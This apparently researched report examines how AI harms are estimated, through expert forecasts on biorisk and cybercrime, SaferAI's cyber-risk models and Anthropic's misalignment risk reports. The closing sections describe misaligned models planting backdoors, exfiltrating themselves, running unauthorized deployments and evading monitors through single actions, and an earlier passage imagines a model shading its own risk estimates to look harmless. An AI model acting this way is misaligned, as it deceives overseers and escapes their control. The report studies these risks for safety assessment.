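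Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That margin is generous, since it would make 10 percent consistent with 1 percent. They cite Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, where 37 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of a malfunction that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. Metaculus forecasts depend heavily on the threshold too. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that a similar question requiring only 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage stood at 80 percent.

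The estimates are far lower for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. LEAP's median expert put the chance that AI causes one by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid.

The panel's forecasts of internet crime come closest to an estimate of annual uplift. The median expert expects people to report losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 if AI advances slowly, and $70 billion if it advances rapidly. These experts therefore attribute $24 billion a year to faster progress, not to AI as a whole, because criminals would have AI in both scenarios. Anyone can check the forecasts against the FBI's reports, although the totals will depend partly on how many victims come forward.

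FRI has studied one severe harm in more detail. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked for the risk under various assumptions about AI.

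| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

These conditional estimates are more useful to a funder than a single probability because they show how much the experts think a measure would help. In the influenza scenario, safeguards and screening reduce the estimated annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that would prevent an average of at least 850 deaths a year.

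Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. With that condition met, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied an annual risk of 1.5 percent for 2028, five times their unconditional estimate.

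Later forecasters did not accept that conclusion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, although they used a slightly broader definition that also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. Safeguards might account for some of the gap, and the two surveys had different respondents. Still, the experts in the first survey probably gave the virology test too much weight, which suggests that it is hard to predict how much a test result will change one's estimate of a risk.

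Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI models had not significantly helped novices. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median forecast would be 0.7 percent. A fivefold improvement in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker must also have the motive, obtain the materials and release the virus.

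### How accurate the forecasts have been

The Forecasting Research Institute's best evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers.

On AI, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. The four questions covered three sets of test problems and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7 percent chance, and experts 24.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. All four forecasts depended on how fast AI would improve in general, so the errors are closer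 to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous questions in mathematics. They put it at 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, Aigazine reported. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list, was proved with AI in November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed.

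But people can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the harm. Before the laboratory trial ended, Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected 27 percent of novices with AI models to complete the three core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without them. In fact, 5.2 percent of novices with models and 6.6 percent of those without them did so. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 40 and 30 percent, while superforecasters predicted 16 and 8 percent, but the groups were too small to show who forecasts better. Forecasters in the tournament expected too little from the models on tests, while those in the trial expected too much from novices using them in a laboratory. An estimate of risk needs both kinds of forecast, and there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

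Across all 38 tournament questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters' accuracy had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risk, so their short-term results didn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

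LEAP's forecasts of internet crime can also be compared with a trend. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If they kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. The median expert forecast is lower, at $70 billion with rapid AI progress and $46 billion with slow progress. The experts may have good reasons to think growth will slow, but the tournament results are a reason to ask what those are before choosing either forecast over the trend.

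The median forecast in the tournament was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the assumption of no change, though not the assumption that the trend would continue. This supports asking many people, but it doesn't show that discussion improves their answers, because a median cancels some individual errors even without discussion.

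There is less evidence that discussion itself improves estimates. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together after they saw one another's answers and the trial's results. Because they saw both at once, the effect of each is unknown, and closer agreement doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate. In the Delphi study, experts could read their colleagues' reasons and AI-written summaries, but the survey form already contained their earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Nobody can yet check whether the final estimates were better than the first ones. Even in 2030, people may disagree about whether some outcomes on the scale, such as a global breakdown of trust, have occurred.

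Specific questions are easier to score, but the result can depend on a small detail. LEAP's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

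### Opinion or measurement

The case for surveys is strongest where there are no data. Without using judgement, a funder there cannot choose between an annual risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 1,000. Deciding to spend nothing also relies on a judgement about the risk, usually an unwritten one. A survey records the estimates and the reasons for them, so other people can challenge them. Experts can also fill gaps in a larger calculation by estimating single steps instead of the whole risk, as they do in some models of cyber harm.

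The objection is that a survey makes opinions look like measurements. The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. With ten times as many respondents, the interval would be about a third as wide, but any bias they shared would remain. Individual forecasters can also be unsure of their own estimates. One of Samotsvety's forecasters reported wavering between 0.2 and 20 percent. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a 2023 collection of estimates of existential risk, notes that many of the people who made them called them rough or said they changed from day to day.

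Warnings about how to interpret these estimates are often overlooked. Saeri and colleagues state in a note that their figures summarize belief, not real-world frequencies, and that 10 percent is only a reference level. But in their discussion, they argue that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and they cite guidelines for dams. Engineers can assess a dam by inspecting it and studying records of dams that failed. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so applying the same limit treats the experts' averages as more reliable than the evidence justifies.

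The objection is weaker when a survey defines a single outcome and reports how widely the answers vary. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent a year, a 200-fold difference, with a median of 0.3 percent. A funder doesn't need a more precise estimate to support research that would be worthwhile at both ends of that range. If the research would be worthwhile only near the top, the median alone can't justify funding it, and the funder needs to know why the experts disagree.

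## Models that calculate annual harm from scenarios

An analyst who doubts experts' overall estimates can break a harmful scenario into steps, estimate each step separately and multiply the results. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks, has adapted the approach to cybercrime.

### The nuclear precedent

US regulators once argued that nobody needed to know how likely the worst reactor accident was, because the reactor's physical barriers would contain it. In 1966 experts recognized that a melting core could breach those barriers in a large reactor. Regulators then had to show that such accidents were improbable enough, so they needed to estimate the probability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published estimates in 1975 in the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson,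 Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses its emergency cooling only if both of its pumps fail, and that each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. An event tree works forward from a first mishap. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the cooling then fails one time in 10,000, the core overheats once in 10 million reactor-years. But if both pumps depend on a power supply that fails one time in 1,000, the cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000. An analyst who overlooks the shared power supply will underestimate how often the core overheats by a factor of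 about 11, even if the arithmetic is correct.

A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that WASH-1400 greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, and the NRC partly rejected the study's findings in 1979. The study's conclusions about the sources of risk held up better. Regulators had concentrated on spectacular failures such as the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. An accident of this kind happened in March 1979, when a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

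The NRC later adopted a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one per century for 100 reactors. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming this rate from the accident record alone would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. US aviation rules similarly require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once per billion flight hours.

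AI developers' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on how much harm it may cause. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI describe a six-step method intended to support claims about harm, for example that if a model passes a certain score on a test, annual damage will exceed $1 billion with 90 percent confidence.

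### From a scenario to a dollar figure

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe each cyberattack by its attacker, target and method. With help from four cybersecurity experts, they narrowed the possible combinations to nine, favoring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. Because of the last criterion, the results leave out attacks that AI hardly helps.

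They then break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods, lists 14 kinds of step in an attack, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every step in its scenario does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If a scenario has seven steps, raising the chance of each from 70 to 75 percent raises the overall chance from 8 to 13 percent.

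The third step is to estimate the baseline. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the researchers used surveys by security companies, police reports and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. They considered ten criminal groups of about ten people each:

10 groups × 200 attacks a year × 6.4% success × about $0.8 million = $102 million a year

About four-fifths of the damage is the cost of recovery and the rest is ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't. The researchers assumed that about 30 percent pay, based on two sources, but a survey by the security firm Sophos implied at least 56 percent. The higher figure would raise the damage per attack by about 18 percent. As a check, the researchers calculated that if all ransomware criminals earned as much as these, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis put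 the real total for 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are reassuringly close, but the comparison tests only the ransoms, not the much larger recovery costs.

Fourth, the analysts choose key risk indicators, measurable quantities that let them infer how much AI helps. Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 sets of hacking tests and kept two. Cybench consists of 40 competition exercises, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither suits every factor. For example, the researchers used Cybench for ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography exercises give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files.

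In the fifth step, experts translate test results into uplift. They estimate each factor assuming that attackers have an AI able to solve exercises up to a given difficulty. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give 50 estimates per round, each with a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. Using a variant of the Delphi method, the experts discussed their answers and then estimated again. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for the small-firm ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted it to answer as five people with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

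Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the products form a distribution of possible annual losses. Because each round uses only one expert's answers, a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied by each other and not by other experts' lower ones.

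The average of such a distribution can be much higher than the product of the best guesses. For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely value (the best guess) and *b* the highest. If an expert's values are 5, 10 and 45, the mean is 15, which is 1.5 times the best guess. If four independent factors each had a mean 1.5 times their best guess, the average harm would be about five times the product of the best guesses.

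### How modest changes multiply

To see how uplift arises, suppose 100 attackers each make two attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million in damage. Then suppose AI raises all four numbers a little.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 | 18% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 | 40% |
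| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | × 1.4 | 33% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | × 1.1 | 9% |
| Annual harm | $10 million | $27.7 million | × 2.8 | 100% |

No factor rises by more than half, but annual harm nearly triples. The last column uses Shapley values to divide this increase among the factors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of the ratio by which it rose, divided by the logarithm of the ratio by which annual harm rose. The shares suggest where a defense would help most. If better security returned the success rate to 5 percent and nothing else changed, annual harm would fall from $27.7 million to $19.8 million.

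Errors multiply in the same way. If all four estimates in the third column were 20 percent too high, the result would be about twice the true figure, and the real uplift would be 1.3 instead of 2.8. A reviewer could easily consider each estimate reasonable.

### What the nine cyber models found

The results compare the baseline with two levels of AI. One is the best AI available in October 2025, which solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The other is a hypothetical AI that can solve every exercise in both benchmarks. With the October 2025 AI, the estimated annual harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

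| Attacker | Attack | Estimated harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect a company's payments | Higher, with the largest uplift of the nine |
| One to three criminals | Stealing data with bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| Group of about ten professionals | Overloading a company's website | Higher |
| Group of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a small firm | Higher |
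| Group of about ten professionals | Ransomware against a large firm | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Blackout at a regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading state hackers | Blackout at a major electricity company | Higher |
| A major state's top hacking unit | Stealing weapons designs | Lower |

A finding that AI makes an attack less harmful is odd, since attackers could simply not use it. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The first is Claude's reasoning that AI tools would hinder or mislead highly skilled attackers. The second is that Claude's ranges tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. In the formula above, with a best guess of 10, replacing the range of 5 to 45 with 8 to 12 reduces the mean from 15 to 10. The same distortion lowered individual factors in three of the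 other scenarios, so their estimated uplift may be too small.

The finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios is weak evidence about how widely AI helps criminals, because the researchers selected scenarios in which they expected uplift, and the two exceptions may be partly statistical accidents. The causes of the uplift are more interesting because they varied. No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI also did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. Someone who assumed that AI mainly produces more attackers, or mainly better ones, would misjudge some of these scenarios.

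The spread is very wide. For ransomware against small firms, Claude's estimates gave these results:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, with late-2025 AI | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Annual loss, with late-2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Annual loss, with AI that solves both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

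With late-2025 AI, the top of the range for annual loss is about 200 times the bottom. The more capable AI nearly doubles the most likely loss, but that increase is small compared with the uncertainty at either level of capability. The most likely loss with late-2025 AI, $103 million, is almost identical to the $102 million baseline, but comparing the two doesn't show whether AI adds to the loss. The baseline multiplies best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is probably far higher. If the losses followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for products of many factors, the average would be about $450 million. A funder calculating expected annual harm needs the average, which depends heavily on the rare high values that are hardest to estimate.

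Human experts gave much higher estimates for this scenario than Claude did, in some cases implying a total increase more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. If the number of groups, the number of attacks and the damage were all 70 percent lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. The human estimates have problems too. One expert apparently had not looked at the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. The experts' average loss was also above the middle half of their own distribution, because a small share of very high values pulled it up.

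Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as ranking which defenses to improve first. For example, the human experts estimated that attackers without AI were more likely to fail at gaining higher privileges on a machine than at moving to other machines. With late-2025 AI the order was reversed, which would make research on stopping attackers from spreading through a network more valuable. Comparisons within one scenario based on human answers deserve more weight than comparisons between scenarios that Claude estimated, because Claude's uplift estimates were sometimes lower for an AI that could solve harder exercises, even though, according to the prompt, such an AI could also solve all the easier ones.

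### Orders of magnitude instead of dollars

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that AI risks can't be given precise probabilities. Probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that WASH-1400 made prominent, works well for power stations because engineers can divide them into parts with known failure rates. A neural network can't be divided this way, and it may fail in ways nobody has anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

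Their assessors therefore place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, each typically covering an order of magnitude. The formula they suggest for likelihood, which Murray and colleagues quote in their methodology paper, has three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a model can write a certain kind of malicious code, and estimates a 2 percent chance that someone will misuse this ability within a year and a 5 percent chance that such misuse would lead to serious harm. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.0009, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A matrix then combines this band with one of several levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give a risk level from one to ten. When testers have closely examined an existing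 model, the first probability will often be near zero or one. Most of the uncertainty is then about the other two probabilities, and capability tests do little to reduce it.

The bands discourage people from treating 0.0009 as a measurement, but they don't remove the uncertainty. If an assessor knows each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, the product could vary by a factor of a thousand and cover three bands. The bands also hide changes that matter to a funder. The uplift of 2.8 in the invented example would move a risk into the next tenfold band less than half the time, and a research project that cut the risk by a third would usually leave the rating unchanged. Broad bands can separate dangers that differ a hundredfold, but an analyst comparing two projects aimed at the same danger needs finer estimates, even if they are uncertain.

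The two methods also differ in how they find scenarios. SaferAI selects a small number in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask how each might lead to harm. They also trace paths backward from possible harms. This should turn up hazards that a list of familiar attacks would miss, but it produces far more scenarios to assess. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice "potentially overwhelming".

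### Missing scenarios and moving targets

Jackson and colleagues point out that adding up a handful of scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and the team includes both Wisakanto and researchers from SaferAI, so some of the criticism applies to their own work. A lower bound can help people choose between defenses, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

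A calculation from a single scenario can leave out much of the harm. The ransomware scenario covers only ten of an estimated 200 criminal groups of that kind, and its ransoms come to about 2.6 percent of the worldwide total. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios involves a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organization GovAI, puts the expected annual damage from data-destroying worms at tens of billions of dollars if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write attack code of the highest quality. The estimate does not include the chance that AI will reach that level, but this omitted scenario could involve more than a hundred times as much harm as the ransomware scenario.

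Starting from an estimate of total harm avoids this problem. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, another GovAI report, is meant to provide a baseline for all cybercrime, partly because companies and governments have considered tying safeguards to the amount of harm AI adds. The report raises the possibility of acting when AI increases cybercrime by 10 percent. That increase would be $10 billion a year if the yearly damage were $100 billion, and $50 billion if it were $500 billion. A total leaves no gaps between scenarios, but it doesn't show which attacks AI makes worse or what research might prevent them.

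Adding detail to each scenario doesn't necessarily make up for missing scenarios. Participants in the workshop warned that detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor, because every added part needs another guess. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs that might be correlated grows even faster, from ten pairs with five factors to 45 with ten. Most risk models assume that the factors are independent. That is doubtful for AI, since an AI model that writes good malicious code is probably also good at helping that code avoid detection.

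Assuming that the factors vary independently can lower the estimate considerably. Suppose each of four factors is equally likely to be half its average or one and a half times its average. The average harm is the product of the four averages if the factors vary independently, but about 2.6 times that if they all rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues limit the problem by tying the factors to AI test scores and taking each simulated set of values from one expert. They don't model the remaining correlations. Doing so would require more estimates from the same experts and could add as much uncertainty as it removed.

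A fixed set of numbers also can't represent how attackers and defenders respond to each other. In the invented example, higher profits might attract 200 attackers instead of 120, which would raise the uplift from 2.8 to 4.6. Or greater losses might lead companies to strengthen their defenses until the success rate returned to 5 percent, which would lower the uplift to 2.0. Murray and colleagues left out new defenses because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner. That may be right for the first year or so, especially for small firms, but an estimate becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

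The nine cyber models also leave out the effect of safeguards on AI systems. They assume that attackers have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities, either by evading its safeguards or by using a modified open model. Adding a factor for the chance of getting that access would be simple. Without it, research on safeguards appears to prevent no harm, so adding it would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to fund that research.

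SaferAI could represent these responses by giving each factor a value for every month and having defenses react to losses, or by simulating individual attackers and defenders. Either approach would require many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues also discuss keeping the models simple and updating them whenever a much more capable AI appears or a new kind of attack is discovered. That seems more practical while so few people can supply the estimates, although participants worried that there was too little money even for this.

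### Many small guesses or one large one

Estimating ten factors may not give a better answer than asking experts to estimate the annual damage directly. An expert who knows the field can allow for new defenses, criminals who copy a profitable attack, and a government that steps in once losses become alarming. Multiplying separate estimates accounts for these effects only if the analyst has built them in. Experts may also know much more about an AI model than its scores on two sets of exercises.

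One argument for combining small guesses is that narrow questions are easier to think about. Two experts asked for the total damage from ransomware may picture different attackers and victims, in which case their disagreement isn't evidence about how AI changes the risk. Some studies of expert judgement from the 1980s and 1990s found that people gave better estimates when they divided up a problem, though none concerned AI. Separate estimates also show how much each part contributes to the total, which a funder needs to know to choose between, say, research on phishing and research on network security.

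However, if experts agree about every factor but still disagree about the total, some of them must reject the way the analyst has combined the factors. Multiplying the agreed values would hide that dispute. Analysts could detect it by asking experts to estimate both the factors and the total, then investigating any large difference between the calculated total and the experts' own. SaferAI has not yet done this because it lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

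Surveys can also combine the two approaches by specifying what AI can do and then asking experts to estimate the final outcome. The worm study did this. When respondents assumed that the capability was widely available, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues used the same design for epidemics. Such a survey measures how much experts think one capability matters without modeling every step, but it does little to identify the step at which an attack would be easiest to stop.

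SaferAI used a language model because small guesses are expensive to obtain, but this is the least secure part of its method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for eight scenarios, and its Cybench score also defined the best AI of the time. It was therefore estimating how dangerous systems like itself would be in criminals' hands. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of circularity a serious concern, and expect it to grow as models become better at recognizing evaluations. A model with an undisclosed reason to appear harmless could lower every estimate slightly, which would greatly reduce the total.

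*Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports encouraging results from panels of language models that estimated cyber risks. The tests covered how well the panels predicted verifiable results, whether they responded sensibly to evidence, and whether they agreed with human experts. However, the verifiable results came from hacking exercises, not damage done by criminals. Agreement with human experts is also limited evidence of accuracy when the experts differ so much among themselves. Language models seem useful for finding which factors most affect a result, so that scarce human experts can concentrate on those.

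### What validation would require

Murray and colleagues say that extensive use on cybercrime has validated their method. That use shows that people can carry out the method, but not that its estimates are accurate. SaferAI has not yet compared the estimates with recorded attacks and losses, which it would need to do to test them.

A fair test of these models would start with dated forecasts for each scenario. Researchers would then have to count the attackers, attempts and successes and measure the damage, using the same definitions as the forecast. They would need to include failed attacks, which criminals and victims don't usually report. Estimates of damage vary so much between sources that the choice of source could decide whether a forecast passes. Even from complete records of losses, researchers could not tell how much of the harm AI had caused. As AI becomes part of ordinary criminal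 work, there will be few attacks without AI to compare against, so researchers will have to measure the baseline in experiments.

The forecasts also have to be narrow enough that results could show them to be wrong. A 90 percent range of $9 million to $1.75 billion would be consistent with a loss of $20 million or $1 billion, so one year's result would provide little evidence about the model's accuracy. Testing all nine scenarios would help, since about eight of the nine results should fall within their ranges if the ranges are well calibrated. Testing the factors separately would help more, because a model that reached the right total by overestimating the number of attackers and underestimating the damage per attack would be a poor guide to which research to fund.

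Researchers can test some factors in a risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's estimates with the results of uplift trials, such as trials with novice hackers, before feeding those results into the model. For example, the median forecaster of the laboratory trial in biology expected about five times as many novices with AI to succeed as actually did, so an analyst who had put that forecast into a risk model would have overstated the harm fivefold. No trial can measure how many state hackers will attack power stations, so trials will always leave some of the largest factors untested.

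Where no outcome is available, analysts can at least check how much their conclusions depend on uncertain inputs. They can vary each factor across its plausible range and see whether the ranking of defenses changes. They can also compare several models built in different ways, as climate scientists do. If two models' estimates of annual damage differ tenfold but both rank one defense above another, a funder has some reason to prefer the higher-ranked defense. That reason is much weaker if both models use the same test scores and the same language model in the role of expert, because they would then share mistakes.

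## Risk reports by developers and outside assessors

Developers must decide whether to release a model, or keep using it, long before anyone can check a scenario model against real losses. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published reports that combine tests, usage data and judgement to assess the overall catastrophic risk from its existing systems. METR has reviewed several of these reports, and in early 2026 it made its own assessment of four companies.

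### Anthropic's verdicts so far

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company, once its models reach a certain level of ability, to make a written case that it has reduced the danger from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Bowman and colleagues wrote the October 2025 pilot report as practice for this. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the risk they found and didn't argue that the risk met a preset standard. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The evidence gave the most reassurance about plans that a model would have to carry out reliably over a long time without anyone noticing, and less about harm from a single action.

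Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered the whole company, including its safeguards and the models it used only internally. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from new kinds of weapon as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

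For each danger, Anthropic considers both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its own systems add to that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, withdrawing one may prevent almost no harm, even though the five together cause a lot of it. A company can therefore truthfully report a small marginal risk even when the absolute risk is large.

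The rating for misalignment, which the earliest reports called sabotage risk, has risen since the pilot:

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
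| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the November rating should stay at "low", but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he called ratings of this kind "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement call.

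The ratings do not all use the same definition of sabotage. The February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which gave the April rating, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) both excluded honest mistakes. If mistakes made up part of the February risk, the rise since then is larger than the labels indicate. The ratings also cover only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, so a "low" rating does not describe the risk of fraud or dependence on chatbots.

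### How the August argument works

Anthropic treats the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that misaligned models would cause despite its safeguards, and divides that harm by its origin:

expected harm = covered + uncovered + engineered

Covered harm comes from unintended misalignment and follows one of eight pathways. Four of these are the forms of sabotage listed in the April report, such as planting backdoors in code. In the other four, a model copies itself out of the company and runs on its own, sets up a lasting unauthorized deployment inside the company, undermines research at another AI developer, or distorts decisions in a major government. Uncovered harm also comes from unintended misalignment but follows some other pathway. Engineered harm comes from misalignment that a person or another AI deliberately put into the model.

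Anthropic then splits covered harm by the kind of misalignment behind it. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent if it appears only under conditions so narrow that training and testing could miss it. Each kind contributes a product:

contribution = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

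| Kind of misalignment | Chance it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with harm | Low, together with chance | Low |

These equations are true by definition, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so the conclusion depends on the evidence for each term. The probability that known misalignment exists is high because Anthropic has already seen its models misbehave, so this misalignment adds little risk only if the harm it causes is small. Anthropic argues that the harm is small because the models misbehaved while trying to complete their assigned tasks and did not seem to have harmful goals of their own.

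Anthropic offers four arguments against pervasive misalignment in its models. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, and reaches the same judgment from its alignment tests. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which staff deliberately trained models to misbehave, and again based on a review of how it trained the current models. Anthropic combines these into an overall judgment of "very unlikely", which is reasonable if the arguments are independent. If each argument alone cut the odds of pervasive misalignment to a third, all four would cut them to 1/81 of their starting value. But if the arguments share a false premise, the reduction could be much smaller.

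The case for safeguards also relies on Anthropic's expectation that a model would have to try many times to do catastrophic harm, and that staff would catch at least one attempt. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of discovery, independently of the others, 30 attempts would give a 96 percent chance of at least one discovery. The chance would be lower if the attempts were alike, because a monitor that missed one would probably miss the rest. The argument provides little reassurance about harm that takes only one action, which was already the weaker part of the pilot.

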